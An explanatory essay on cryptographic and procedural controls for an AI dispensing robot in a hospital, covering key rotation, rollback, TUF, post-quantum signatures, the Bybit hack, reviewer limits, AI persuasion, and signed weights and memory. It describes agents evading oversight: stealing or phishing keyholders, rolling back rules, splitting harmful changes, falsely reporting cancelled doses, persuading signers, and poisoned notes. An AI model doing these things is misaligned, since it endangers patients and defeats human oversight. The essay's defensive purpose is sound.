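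ICANN planned to replace the root key for the first time in October 2017. Some resolvers report which keys they have, and in the months before the change, a number of these reports suggested that the new key was missing. The reports were unreliable, since some listed keys that the root had never used. Wessels and Arends explain that ICANN postponed the change for a year, which gave it time to contact software developers and operators who hadn't added the new key. The change went ahead in October 2018 with a few disruptions, which they think better preparation would have prevented.

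The second replacement took even longer. ICANN generated the new key in 2024 and published it in January 2025. ICANN (2026) announced that both keys would remain valid during the transition and that the new one would take over signing on 11 October 2026. On 15 October, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) adds that ICANN had received reports of some affected systems and was looking into them. ICANN is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

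A well-run rotation of one key, with no theft or other emergency, takes more than two years, partly because some machines always miss it. Wessels and Arends report that in both rotations, adoption of the new key had passed 95% about 500 days after its publication. Root.cz warns in *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* that a resolver can lose a key it has already accepted if an update or migration wipes its stored data. After the change, a resolver without the new key can't verify any signed answer. A robot without the new key would reject every new rule until a technician visited it.

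Some resolvers also keep revoked keys. About 3.5% of those that send these reports still had the original 2010 key after ICANN revoked it in 2019. If a thief obtained such a key, the revocation would not protect the machines that had missed it.

Automatic rotation also needs a program that can change the list of keys. Wessels and Arends advise administrators to check that the resolver program can write to the directory where it stores its keys. That is reasonable for a resolver, whose operator wants it to work. On the robot, the same access could let the agent exploit any flaw in the running checker to add its own key. A safer design keeps the list read-only during normal work and handles key changes when the robot starts, using a small program that secure boot has verified.

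### Permanent keys and replaceable keys

Designers could permanently fix the verification key in fuses, which would leave the agent no replacement procedure to abuse. But a stolen signing key would then stay valid for the life of the robot, and if the key were lost, nobody could update the rules. If the chance that the hospital loses the key or a thief takes it is 1% each year, the chance of this happening at least once over a robot's 15-year life is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%.

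A compromise is to fix only the root key and use it to approve replaceable keys for everyday use. Since the holders rarely need the root key, they can protect it far better than a key that the pharmacist uses every month. The root key can still fail, and then someone has to fit a new chip to every robot. That may be acceptable for 40 robots in one building, because the arrangement removes the agent's best opportunity, but it would be infeasible for a billion phones.

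PCs are at the other extreme, because several parties can replace their keys. Most machines that use Secure Boot rely on *certificates* (signed statements of who owns a key) that Microsoft issued in 2011 and that expire in 2026. The first expired in June, and Microsoft has been replacing them with a set from 2023. One of these certificates controls changes to the list of accepted signatures, and replacing it requires an update that the PC's manufacturer has signed with its platform key. Owners of old models therefore depend on a manufacturer that may have stopped supporting them or gone out of business.

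A PC that missed the change still starts, because the software that verifies signatures at start-up generally ignores expiry dates. However, the PC can't accept later start-up software and security fixes signed only with the new keys. Ignoring expiry dates kept millions of people's computers from failing to start, but it also means that a key's expiry doesn't stop someone who has stolen it from using it.

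### Old rules with genuine signatures

Suppose the hospital lowers the paracetamol limit from 4 g to 3 g, replacing version 17 of the rule base with version 18. An agent that has saved a copy of version 17 can put it back, and the pharmacist's signature will pass the check because she did sign that version. This is a *rollback*, and it requires neither a leaked key nor any change to the signed file. The ten steps that Wang and colleagues list for updating rules include checks of the hash and the signature but no comparison of versions, so a robot that followed only those steps would accept version 17.

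The checker can block old files by refusing any whose version number is lower than the highest it has accepted. But if it stores that highest number on an ordinary disk, the agent can restore last month's copy of the whole disk, including the old number. The checker needs to keep the number in a *monotonic counter*, a hardware register that can only go up. Trusted Platform Modules include such counters. Fuses also work, with one blown for each revision, but 64 fuses allow only 64 revisions.

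The gate should save and verify the new file before it raises the counter. If it raised the counter to 18 first and lost power before saving the file, it would be left with only version 17, which the counter would no longer allow.

With a version counter, the pharmacist can't fix a mistake in version 18 by reinstalling version 17, and has to sign the old text again as version 19. A thief with the signing key could also sign a file with the highest number the counter can hold. Every genuine revision would then look out of date, even after the hospital had replaced the key. The checker can limit this damage by rejecting any file whose number is more than, say, 100 above the current one.

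The robot can't learn from a version check that a newer version exists. If the agent controls the network connection, it can block version 18, and version 17 will continue to pass the check. Samuel and colleagues call this a *freeze attack*. The attacker can also send false confirmation that the old version is current. Shostack + Friends Blog gives the example of someone who saves a genuine message announcing version 3.1 as the latest and sends it to a target after version 3.2 has come out.

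Expiry dates limit how long a freeze can last. If the pharmacist signs the rules for 30 days at a time, a robot that receives nothing new will stop using them within a month. But she has to sign again every month even when nothing has changed, and if she forgets, every robot stops on the same day. The gate also needs a clock that the agent can't set. Otherwise the agent could turn the clock back to keep version 17 in force indefinitely, or turn it forward to stop the robot.

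The gate doesn't need a calendar if it can reach a trusted server. As in attestation, it sends a fresh random number, and the server signs a reply containing that number and the current version. The gate only needs to repeat this every few hours, which takes a simple timer. However, the server must sign messages automatically all day, so its key has to be on a networked machine.

### Dividing the work between keys

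The offline key that approves rules is too well protected to sign a fresh message every hour, and the key on the server is too exposed to approve rules. Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) around this difference. It gives separate keys to four roles, each of which signs its own file. (Their paper calls the snapshot role "release".)

| Role | What its file contains | What it protects against |
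|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many must sign | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The hash and length of each file to install | False or altered files |
| Snapshot | The current version of the other lists | Combinations of files from different dates |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, with a short expiry time | Freeze attacks |

The snapshot role protects against a subtler problem than rollback, in which a robot combines genuine files that the pharmacist never meant to be used together. Suppose the robot's limits and its table of products are separate files, and the hospital has changed suppliers, so a product code that used to mean a 500 mg tablet now means a 1 g tablet. A robot with the new limits and the old table would count each 1 g tablet as 500 mg of paracetamol.

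To look for new rules, the robot downloads the timestamp file and checks its signature and expiry time. If the snapshot has changed, the robot downloads it to see which other lists are new. If the root file is among them, the robot starts again with the new keys. Otherwise it checks each rule file it receives against the hash in the targets list. It also rejects any list older than the last one it saw.

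Using separate keys limits the damage when one leaks. A thief with only the timestamp key can hide new rules until one of the other signed files expires. A thief who also has the snapshot key can combine old and new files. The targets key is useless alone, because the robot won't accept a new targets list unless the snapshot and timestamp files refer to it. To install false rules, a thief needs all three keys, or enough of the root keys to appoint new holders for every role.

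This gives less protection if the hospital automates the timestamp and snapshot roles on one server, as Samuel and colleagues expect some projects to do. A thief who has taken over that server needs only the targets key, so the hospital should keep that key offline and require several signatures for the targets role.

TUF also lets the targets role delegate part of its work. A kidney specialist could have a key that is valid only for the kidney rules, so losing it would endanger only those rules. Samuel and colleagues tested delegation with PyPI, a public collection of more than 8,000 libraries for the Python language, by giving each library its own role. The snapshot file grew to about 1.5 MB because it had to list every role's file, though compression reduced it to 460 KB. For a hospital with a few dozen specialists, the added size would be negligible.

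Samuel and colleagues analyze an attacker that has stolen keys and answers the robot's requests for updates, but isn't running on the robot. TUF therefore doesn't replace the hardware counter or the protected clock. An agent that could edit the robot's record of the last list it saw could still roll the rules back. They also assume that the people who prepare the updates work securely, so the robot would accept a bad rule that has all the required signatures.

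### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer would make much of this custody pointless, because it could calculate the signing key from the public verification key. For RSA, it would factor the large number in the public key using a method Peter Shor published in 1994. Factoring 15 shows how the method works. Dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1, which then repeat, so the cycle has length 4. Raising 2 to half that length gives 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Some starting numbers don't work, so the computer may have to try more than one. For a 3072-bit key, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find its length quickly. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve keys.

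No existing quantum computer is anywhere near large enough to break common signature schemes, but in August 2024 NIST published two standards for signatures that should resist one that is. FIPS 204 defines ML-DSA, which relies on systems of equations with small errors mixed in. School algebra would be enough to solve the equations without the errors, but nobody knows a fast way to solve them with the errors, even on a quantum computer.

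FIPS 205 defines SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. The basic idea goes back to the 1970s. To prepare to sign one bit, the pharmacist picks two secret random numbers, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes their hashes. She signs a 1 by revealing the second number, and anyone can hash it and compare. A 256-bit digest takes 256 such pairs, and she can use each pair only once, since revealing both numbers would let a forger choose either value. SLH-DSA uses Merkle trees to combine a huge supply of similar limited-use keys under a single root. Quantum computers speed up the search for a file with a given hash, but only from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹²⁸ for SHA-256, which is still out of reach.

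A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while the shortest post-quantum signatures in the new standards take 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA and 7,856 for SLH-DSA. A few extra kilobytes on a rule file make no difference to the robot, but they matter for DNS, where answers normally travel in small packets. Root.cz's *Výzvy při nasazení postkvantových algoritmů v DNSSEC* reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, began verifying post-quantum signatures on its public resolver in September 2026, but full protection needs support at every level up to the root.

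Replacing signatures is less urgent than replacing encryption only if machines stop accepting the old type of signature before it can be forged. Someone can record an encrypted message today and read it in 20 years, whereas forging a signature in 20 years is useful only against a machine that still accepts that type. If a manufacturer sells a hospital robot in 2027 with an RSA-only verification program in ROM, and the hospital uses it for 15 years, the robot will still depend on RSA in 2042. A NIST draft from November 2024 proposed to stop allowing RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035.

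A robot that can change algorithms has to do so before a quantum computer can calculate the old signing key. The robot accepts a new key because the old one signed it, so anyone who obtains the old key can send a false replacement that looks just like the pharmacist's. If a robot hasn't switched before that deadline, a technician will have to install the new key by hand.

Switching early carries some risk too, because cryptographers have had less time to attack the new schemes. In 2022, Ward Beullens showed that an ordinary laptop could recover a signing key for the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's competition for post-quantum signatures, in about 53 hours. The robot's designers can guard against a similar failure by requiring both an RSA signature and a post-quantum signature on every file, so that a forger has to break both.

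## When the supervisor signs a bad change

If the pharmacist signs a file that raises the paracetamol limit to 6 g, every robot on the ward will load it, even if her key has never left its chip, the checker has no flaws and the robots' hardware works perfectly. The protections described so far then keep the wrong limit in place, because nobody can lower it without another signature.

A supervisor may put a genuine signature on a harmful change because her screen shows something other than the file she signs, because she can't judge the file, or because someone persuades her that the change is good. An agent allowed to suggest rules can exploit her limited judgement or try to persuade her without touching the key, the checker or the hardware.

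### The debate over signed rewards

The LessWrong user passive_fist, who thought of signing an AI's rewards, imagined an AI that was free to act on the world and might go after the people who controlled the key. In *Open Thread, November 1* (2013), passive_fist therefore proposed dividing the key among several people, perhaps an elected board, and never assembling it in one place.

Passive_fist wanted this to make an attack worth less to the AI than obeying, and didn't claim it would be unbreakable. Suppose the AI would get 100 units of reward for honest work, 1,000 for stealing a key, and nothing for a failed attack, because the board would cut it off. Attacking is then the better choice only if the chance of success is above 10%. If the AI has a 30% chance of deceiving any one board member, a single key holder is worth attacking. If it has to deceive three members independently, its chance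 falls to 0.3³, or 2.7%, and it does better by obeying.

A user called solipsist replied that the AI could bypass both the cryptography and the people by physically triggering the reward itself. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the AI "just has to find a paperweight" to hold it down, however strong the cryptography behind it. Solipsist argued that cryptography would help only if people could calculate signatures silently in their heads, since an AI with sensors everywhere could observe anything they typed or said. Passive_fist objected that this scenario gave the AI sensors in the most secure places while it was still supposed to be under human control.

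A signing chip in an offline room largely answers solipsist's objection, because it computes with the secret key where the agent can't observe it. But once someone enters the PIN, the chip signs any hash it receives, so this answer holds only while the agent can't act in that room, either directly or through a person.

Other replies focused on the people who hold the key. Adele_L suggested torture, though Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that might destroy the key. NancyLebovitz thought that confusing a key holder and then phishing for the key would be about as reliable as torture and less likely to get the AI into trouble. ChristianKl would start by controlling what the key holders hear, reporting the AI's good deeds and hiding the bad ones. Dividing the key among several holders does little against this, because they may all rely on the same reports.

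Passive_fist's calculation also depends on how much the AI would gain from a successful attack. If a stolen key would bring it 100,000 units instead of 1,000, an attack is worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.1%, and 2.7% is well above that. The calculation assumes, too, that the board notices and punishes failed attempts. But when the pharmacist rejects a bad rule suggested by the dispensing robot, the suggestion may look like an honest mistake, and the robot can try again the next day.

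### A screen that showed the wrong transaction

On 21 February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion of the cryptocurrency ether from the exchange Bybit. Major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. Bybit kept the ether in a wallet controlled by a program on the Ethereum network that released funds only when three authorised people signed. The thieves got all three signatures from authorised people, who thought they were approving a routine transfer between Bybit's own accounts.

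Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct how this happened. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers, a group backed by the North Korean state, took over a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and used it to alter the code of that page. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid attention. The altered code did the following:

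1. It checked whether the visitor was about to sign for Bybit's wallet. For everyone else, the page worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer could see.
3. It replaced the transfer with a different instruction and sent that to the signer's own device for a signature.
4. Once the signer had approved it, the code put the original transfer back, so that the next signer would see it too.

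The substituted instruction imitated a transfer of zero tokens but overwrote the stored address of the program the wallet ran. The attackers' program then ran instead, and they emptied the wallet. Similarly, the hospital pharmacist might approve what looks like a new paracetamol limit and unknowingly install a new checker.

Requiring three signatures didn't help, because the same web page deceived all three people. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* quotes Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, as saying that every signer saw the correct address on the page.

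The usual defence is an *independent display*, a screen on the signing device that shows what the device is about to sign. Some hardware wallets have one. When Rivas and colleagues tried the real and the substituted transaction on such a device, it showed different data for each, but most of the data was long strings of digits and letters that a person can't interpret. The most important change was in the "operation" field, which had gone from 0 to 1. Even a signer who noticed the 1 might have accepted it, since Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of that type in January.

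An independent display therefore has to show the change in a form that the signer understands. The pharmacist's signing terminal should keep its own copy of the rules now in force, compare the new file with it and display the result:

*Paracetamol, adults, maximum in 24 hours: 4 g → 6 g*

The terminal has to compute this difference itself. If it displayed a list of changes that came with the file, whoever altered the file could leave the 6 g limit off the list.

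As another check, Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends calculating the transaction's hash on a separate secure workstation and comparing it, byte by byte, with the one on the hardware wallet. Comparing only the beginning and end, as people are often tempted to do, isn't enough. Eight hexadecimal characters hold 32 bits, so an attacker who varies some harmless detail of the bad file will find a match after about 4.3 billion attempts. An ordinary computer can make that many attempts in minutes, but matching all 64 characters is infeasible.

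The wallet's design made the deception worse because the wallet could run almost any instruction with enough signatures, although Bybit mainly needed it for transfers. Rivas and colleagues argue that a simpler wallet, limited to transfers, would have let the devices show readable messages and would have had no way to replace its own program. The robot's checker should likewise accept the pharmacist's key only for rule files. A thief who deceived her with a false screen could then get a bad rule approved, but could not take control of the robot.

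### Four hundred changes a day

Now suppose the display is perfect, and the agent reads new drug research, compares it with the rule base and submits 400 proposed changes a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 20 hours. A pharmacist who does nothing else for eight hours has 72 seconds for each change. The hospital could hire more reviewers, but if every change needs three signatures, it would have to pay for 60 hours of reviewing a day.

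Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer has a 99% chance of catching each bad change, independently of the others, she has about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of approving at least one out of 500. On average, she will approve five. To bring the chance of approving any below 1%, she would have to catch 99.998% of bad changes.

If one proposal in 100 is bad, the agent has to submit 50,000 proposals to include 500 bad ones, which takes 125 days at 400 a day. With a limit of 20 a day, it takes almost seven years, and the pharmacist needs only an hour a day to review them. The limit also means the hospital gives up some useful revisions.

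Having several signers helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. If two reviewers each miss 1% of bad changes, both miss the same one 0.01% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 500 bad changes gets through falls to about 4.9%. A third such reviewer lowers that chance to 0.05%. But some changes may be bad for a reason no reviewer could see, such as an interaction with a drug the hospital adopts next year. If even one bad change in 200 is like this, the chance that at least one of the 500 gets through stays at around 92%, however many reviewers there are.

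The hospital can do better if it stops accepting proposals from the agent after catching the first bad change. A bad change can then get through only if the reviewer misses the first one, which has a probability of 1%. This is the punishment that passive_fist was relying on. It is hard to carry out because honest mistakes look much like deliberate ones. A hospital that depends on the agent to keep its rules up to date will be reluctant to suspend it over a misplaced decimal point, and the staff may start finding innocent explanations.

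Reviews are quicker and more accurate when each change is small and readable. The pharmacist can judge "4 g → 6 g" in seconds, but she could easily miss the same change in a new 300-page file. The agent should therefore submit one change at a time, with the old and new values side by side.

But changes that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the agent first proposes that a consultant may exempt palliative patients from the 4 g paracetamol limit, which may be reasonable near the end of life. Three months later, it proposes that the hospital's computer should classify patients as palliative automatically, so that they get the right meals and visiting hours. A reviewer who sees only the second change has no reason to think about paracetamol. To catch the problem, someone has to test the whole rule base after every change, for example by running last year's orders through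 the old and new versions and checking every order where the results differ. That would reveal newly exempt patients only if last year's orders included some.

### A persuasive proposal

The pharmacist may read a proposal carefully, understand it and still reach the wrong conclusion because the agent argued well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing the persuasiveness of current AI models with that of skilled people. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

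In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included championship debaters, who chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

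Across the first two experiments, the AI models moved people's ratings by about 13.9 points compared with the control group. The debaters did worse, even after the researchers gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before a reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | – |
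| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage came from the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was. Whether the claims were true made little difference. Participants who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up.

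The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

These results don't show how often an AI could persuade a trained signer to approve a dangerous rule. The participants were paid volunteers who discussed political questions on which reasonable people disagree, and they faced no penalty for a wrong answer. A pharmacist knows her subject, can look up the toxic dose of paracetamol and could lose her licence. A 14-point rise in agreement also doesn't mean a 14% chance of a signature. I expect the effect to be much smaller on a question with a well-known answer, such as the 4 g limit. It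 could be large for an obscure interaction between two new drugs, where the pharmacist has no firm opinion and the agent has read the published research.

The reason for the AI's advantage is more likely to apply here than the exact numbers. If checking a claim takes two minutes, checking 37 takes 74 minutes, but the conversations lasted only about 14. A busy signer will check a few claims and accept the rest unchecked. The hospital can make this harder to exploit by limiting each proposal to the change itself, a 50-word reason and one or two references, and by ruling out live conversation. This would reduce the agent's influence but not remove it, since the restricted AI still moved people by roughly 10 points.

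A compulsory delay gives the signer time to check the references and ask a colleague who hasn't talked to the agent. It may also let the effect of the conversation wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They didn't measure it after a day or a week, so it's unclear whether a delay short enough for a hospital would reduce it much.

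Delays also hold up urgent corrections. The hospital could let the pharmacist lower a limit immediately but make her wait a week to raise one. That works for paracetamol, where a stricter limit rarely puts anyone in danger, but a lower maximum for an antidote could kill a patient who needs the full dose.

Adding signers protects against persuasion by the agent only if the signers judge the change independently. At least one of them should review it without seeing the agent's arguments and look for evidence against it.

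### Deciding before the agent reads

Another remedy is to have the supervisor decide the content of a change before the agent has seen anything that could influence it. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, developed this for agents that request signatures on documents and software on someone's behalf. Like the hardware at Red Hat, the device that holds the signing key can't distinguish a request that reflects what the operator wants from one that follows an instruction an attacker planted in an email the agent read.

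Their solution is for the operator to hash the exact document to be signed and register the hash with the program that guards the device. The operator does this before the agent starts and reads any outside material, and the agent has no access to the registration command. If the agent later requests a signature on any other document, the hashes don't match, and the program refuses in less than a millisecond without interpreting anything.

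Sambrook and Sovio tested their complete system on three language models that tend to follow planted instructions. The attacks succeeded in 26 of 144 trials without the protections and in none with them. In 36 of those trials the attacker tried to obtain the key, which the hardware protected. In the other 108 the attacker tried to get the wrong file signed, which the hash comparison guarded against.

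The pharmacist could use the same method when she already knows what change she wants. She decides to lower the limit to 3 g, writes the new file and registers its hash. The agent can then read whatever it needs to test the file against old orders and prepare it for the robots, but it can't get a different file signed. This protects her decision from later interference, but the decision could still be wrong, and the method doesn't help if the agent persuaded her the week before.

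Often nobody can know the content in advance. Sambrook and Sovio give the example of a programmer who asks an agent to find and fix a bug. The fix doesn't exist until the agent has read the code, so there is nothing to hash. The same is true if the pharmacist asks the robot to read this month's research and suggest new limits. In such cases Sambrook and Sovio's system sends every request to a person.

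With this policy on, the success rate of attacks on two of the models fell from 87% and 100% to zero. But nobody reviewed the requests in these trials, and they counted as blocked when they expired unanswered. The result shows that the system won't sign without a person's approval, but not how often a tired person would have approved the attacker's file. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge the danger of approval fatigue, but their prototype doesn't limit how many requests reach the operator.

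They also tried using a second language model to screen requests. It compared the operator's original instruction with the file's name, size and partial hash, but didn't see the contents. The operator had asked for a signature on "contract.txt". When the attacker substituted "appendix_b.txt", the model blocked every attempt, but when the substitute was called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", it blocked none of the 60 attempts. An agent that chooses how to describe its own proposals could exploit the same weakness, so a screening model might save the pharmacist some time but shouldn't be able to approve anything.

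When the pharmacist can't specify the exact change, she may still be able to set bounds on it. Sambrook and Sovio suggest applying the principle to payments by fixing the amount and recipient before an agent reads the invoice. Rivas and colleagues think an internal service that checked transactions against preset policies might have prevented the Bybit theft. Before the robot starts on this month's research, the pharmacist could register a rule that its proposals may lower the paracetamol limit to as little as 2 g but may never raise it. The signing terminal would then reject a file that set the limit at 6 g, even if the robot had since convinced her that it was safe.

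She has to choose these bounds before she knows what the research contains. If some patients turn out to need a limit of 1.5 g, the terminal will refuse that correct change too, until she sets new bounds. The hospital should require a waiting period and a colleague's approval before she does so, because an agent that can persuade her to change the bounds is no longer limited by them.

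## Knowledge that the signature does not cover

An agent can get around a limit without replacing it or persuading a pharmacist if it can change the numbers that the limit applies to. Suppose a patient has received 1 g of paracetamol at 8 pm, midnight, 4 am and 8 am, a total of 4 g, so the gate should refuse any more until the evening. The gate records each dose when it opens the drawer, so the robot can't leave one out. But nurses drop tablets and patients refuse them, so the ward needs a way to cancel an entry, and the robot is allowed to report cancellations. It falsely reports that the midnight and 4 am doses came back unopened, and the recorded total falls to 2 g. The robot then orders 1 g at noon and another at 4 pm. The gate approves both because the recorded totals are 3 g and 4 g, but the patient has had 6 g in 20 hours.

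Nobody has touched the rule base. Its signature still passes, and the gate applied the 4 g limit correctly both times.

A rule works correctly only if the system has true facts about the patient and its software gives words such as "adult" and "24 hours" the meaning the pharmacist intended. In an agent built on a language model, the rule may also depend on behaviour that training has stored in the weights. A change in any of these can allow an overdose while the signature on the rules stays valid.

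### Facts that other people and machines supply

*AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer in Schneier on Security, divides data integrity into four kinds. Input integrity concerns the quality and authenticity of data entering a system. Processing integrity means the system transforms data correctly, and storage integrity means the data stays correct in storage and transit. Contextual integrity means using information only in ways that respect people's expectations. A signature on the rule base supports storage integrity. The false cancellations were a failure of input integrity, and signing the dose table afterwards would only have preserved them.

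The essay's example of an input failure is the fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, which happened because faulty sensor data made an automated system repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down. The essay recommends signing sensor data and comparing several sources. A signature stops anyone from inserting a false reading between the sensor and the computer, but a broken sensor's wrong readings will still carry valid signatures, and only a comparison with another source can reveal them.

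The hospital could have each fact signed by whoever is in the best position to know it.

| Fact the gate needs | Possible signer | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dose dispensed | The drawer's controller | The patient didn't swallow it |
| Dose cancelled | A nurse, with her badge | She picked the wrong patient |
| Patient's weight | The ward scales | Someone else was standing on them |
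| Paracetamol taken at home | The nurse who asked | The patient forgot some |
| Strength of a tablet | The pharmacist | The supplier has changed the product |

The pharmacist would then sign a list of who may supply which fact, leaving the robot's key off it. This stops the robot from cancelling doses by itself. The robot could still tell a busy nurse that the midnight dose came back unopened and ask her to confirm, so the safeguard would still depend on her judgement.

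### When words change their meaning

The gate can approve an overdose even if every fact is true. Suppose it works out "in 24 hours" with a function from the hospital's general software, and an update makes that function count from midnight instead of over the previous 24 hours. A patient who receives 1 g at 2 pm, 6 pm, 10 pm, 2 am, 6 am and 10 am has had 6 g in 20 hours, but the gate approves every dose because only 3 g falls on each date.

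NASA lost the $328 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a similar mismatch. According to Schneier on Security, Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds, while NASA's navigation software expected newton-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds. A signature could have shown that every number arrived unaltered, but the navigation software would still have misread each one by that factor.

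The solution is to put the definitions in the signed file. The pharmacist can define the period as the 86,400 seconds before the order and an adult as anyone born at least 18 years before it. The gate should also refuse any product missing from the signed table. Otherwise, a new cold remedy that contains paracetamol would count as containing none.

Some words in a signed rule still need interpretation. If a rule permits a larger dose "in an emergency", someone has to decide what counts as an emergency. An agent that makes this decision can widen the exception case by case without changing the rule's text.

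### Signing a model's weights

If a language model decides what counts as an emergency, its working definition of the word is somewhere in its weights. The supervisor can sign the weights too. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way. A hospital that verifies the signature knows that the publisher signed the model it is running and that the files have not changed since.

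The signature doesn't show how the model will behave. Fixed weights give fixed next-word probabilities for a given text, but a different text can change them. The same signed model may treat a patient's pain after surgery as routine in the morning and as an emergency in the afternoon, once its input includes a note that a consultant considers all such pain urgent.

The pharmacist can test the model before she signs it. If she runs 3,000 cases and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 0.1%, because a model with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing every case (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). But a robot that handles 1,000 orders a day could still make nearly one mistake a day. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real orders. The tests would probably miss a *backdoor*, which is harmful behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only after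 a rare trigger.

A robot that keeps learning creates a further difficulty. Each training step replaces a weight *w* with

*w* − *η* × *g*

where *g* measures how fast the model's error grows as *w* increases, and *η* is a small step size. If *w* is 0.5, *g* is 0.2 and *η* is 0.001, the new weight is 0.4998. The model behaves almost exactly as before, but its hash is completely different and the checker refuses to load it. The signature is working as designed. It detects every change, and it cannot distinguish a step that taught the robot a new drug name from one that taught it to ignore the limit.

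The hospital could train a copy of the model and have the pharmacist test and sign the result once a month, but then the robot would never use anything it had learned since the last signing. The hospital could instead freeze the signed weights and store what the robot learns in an *adapter*, a small file of numbers that the software combines with them. A grid of 4096 × 4096 weights holds 16.8 million numbers. An adapter for it can consist of two strips of 4096 × 8 numbers, which the software multiplies to get a full-sized grid of corrections. The strips hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many, so the hospital can easily store, compare and remove them. But a small adapter can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so the signature on the original weights gives little protection if the robot can write to the adapter.

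### Notes the agent writes for itself

Many agents have fixed weights and learn by saving notes, which they look up in later sessions. The supervisor can't sign these notes in advance, and an agent that had to wait for a signature on each one would have no working memory. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on the security of AI agents and related engineering, and found the field weak on protecting persistent memory.

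An obvious step is to give the agent its own key, separate from the supervisor's, and sign each note as the agent writes it. If someone later edits a note or inserts one from outside, verification fails. A valid signature proves that someone used the agent's key to sign exactly those words, but not that the words are true or that the agent had a good reason to write them.

Suppose a web page on pain relief includes the sentence "Dr Hall's patients are exempt from the usual paracetamol limit." The robot reads the page, writes a summary and saves it under its own key. Three weeks later, it looks up one of Dr Hall's patients and finds its own signed summary, which does not mention the web page.

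*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system in which each entry lists the entries it was based on. Each entry also has a trust number: 0 for material from the user or the host program, 1 for notes based on trusted material, 2 for notes based on untrusted material, and 3 for anything from outside. For each source of a note, a weight between 0 and 1 estimates how much that source influenced the note. The note takes the highest (least trusted) number among the sources whose weight exceeds a threshold *τ*.

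Suppose *τ* is 0.3 and the robot bases a note on a message from the pharmacist (trust 0, weight 0.7) and the web page (trust 3, weight 0.5). Both weights exceed the threshold, so the note gets the web page's 3. The robot can use the note to answer a question, but the gate refuses any sensitive action that relies on it. Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust passes down a chain of notes, however many sessions it spans, provided every link's weight exceeds the threshold. The proof is short because each note is at least as untrusted as any source that counts towards it.

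The signature covers an entry's text, sources and trust number, so nobody can relabel the entry later. A Merkle tree records every entry, and deleting one leaves a signed marker in its place. Investigators could therefore learn that the robot had once saved the claim about Dr Hall, even if someone had deleted it.

Ouyang and Hou tested the system with a script that played both the attacker and the agent, so the results below show whether the mechanism works, not how any real model would react.

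| Attack on the memory | No defence | Signatures only | Signatures and sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider writes an entry with an unregistered key | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Outsider gets a poisoned entry saved under the agent's key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Agent summarises a planted text and saves the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In small tests, real models summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in another. GPT-5.3-Codex took the planted action in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with it. That is too few trials to show that the true rate with protection is zero, since its 95% confidence interval extends to 16%. GPT-5.2 never took the action, even without protection.

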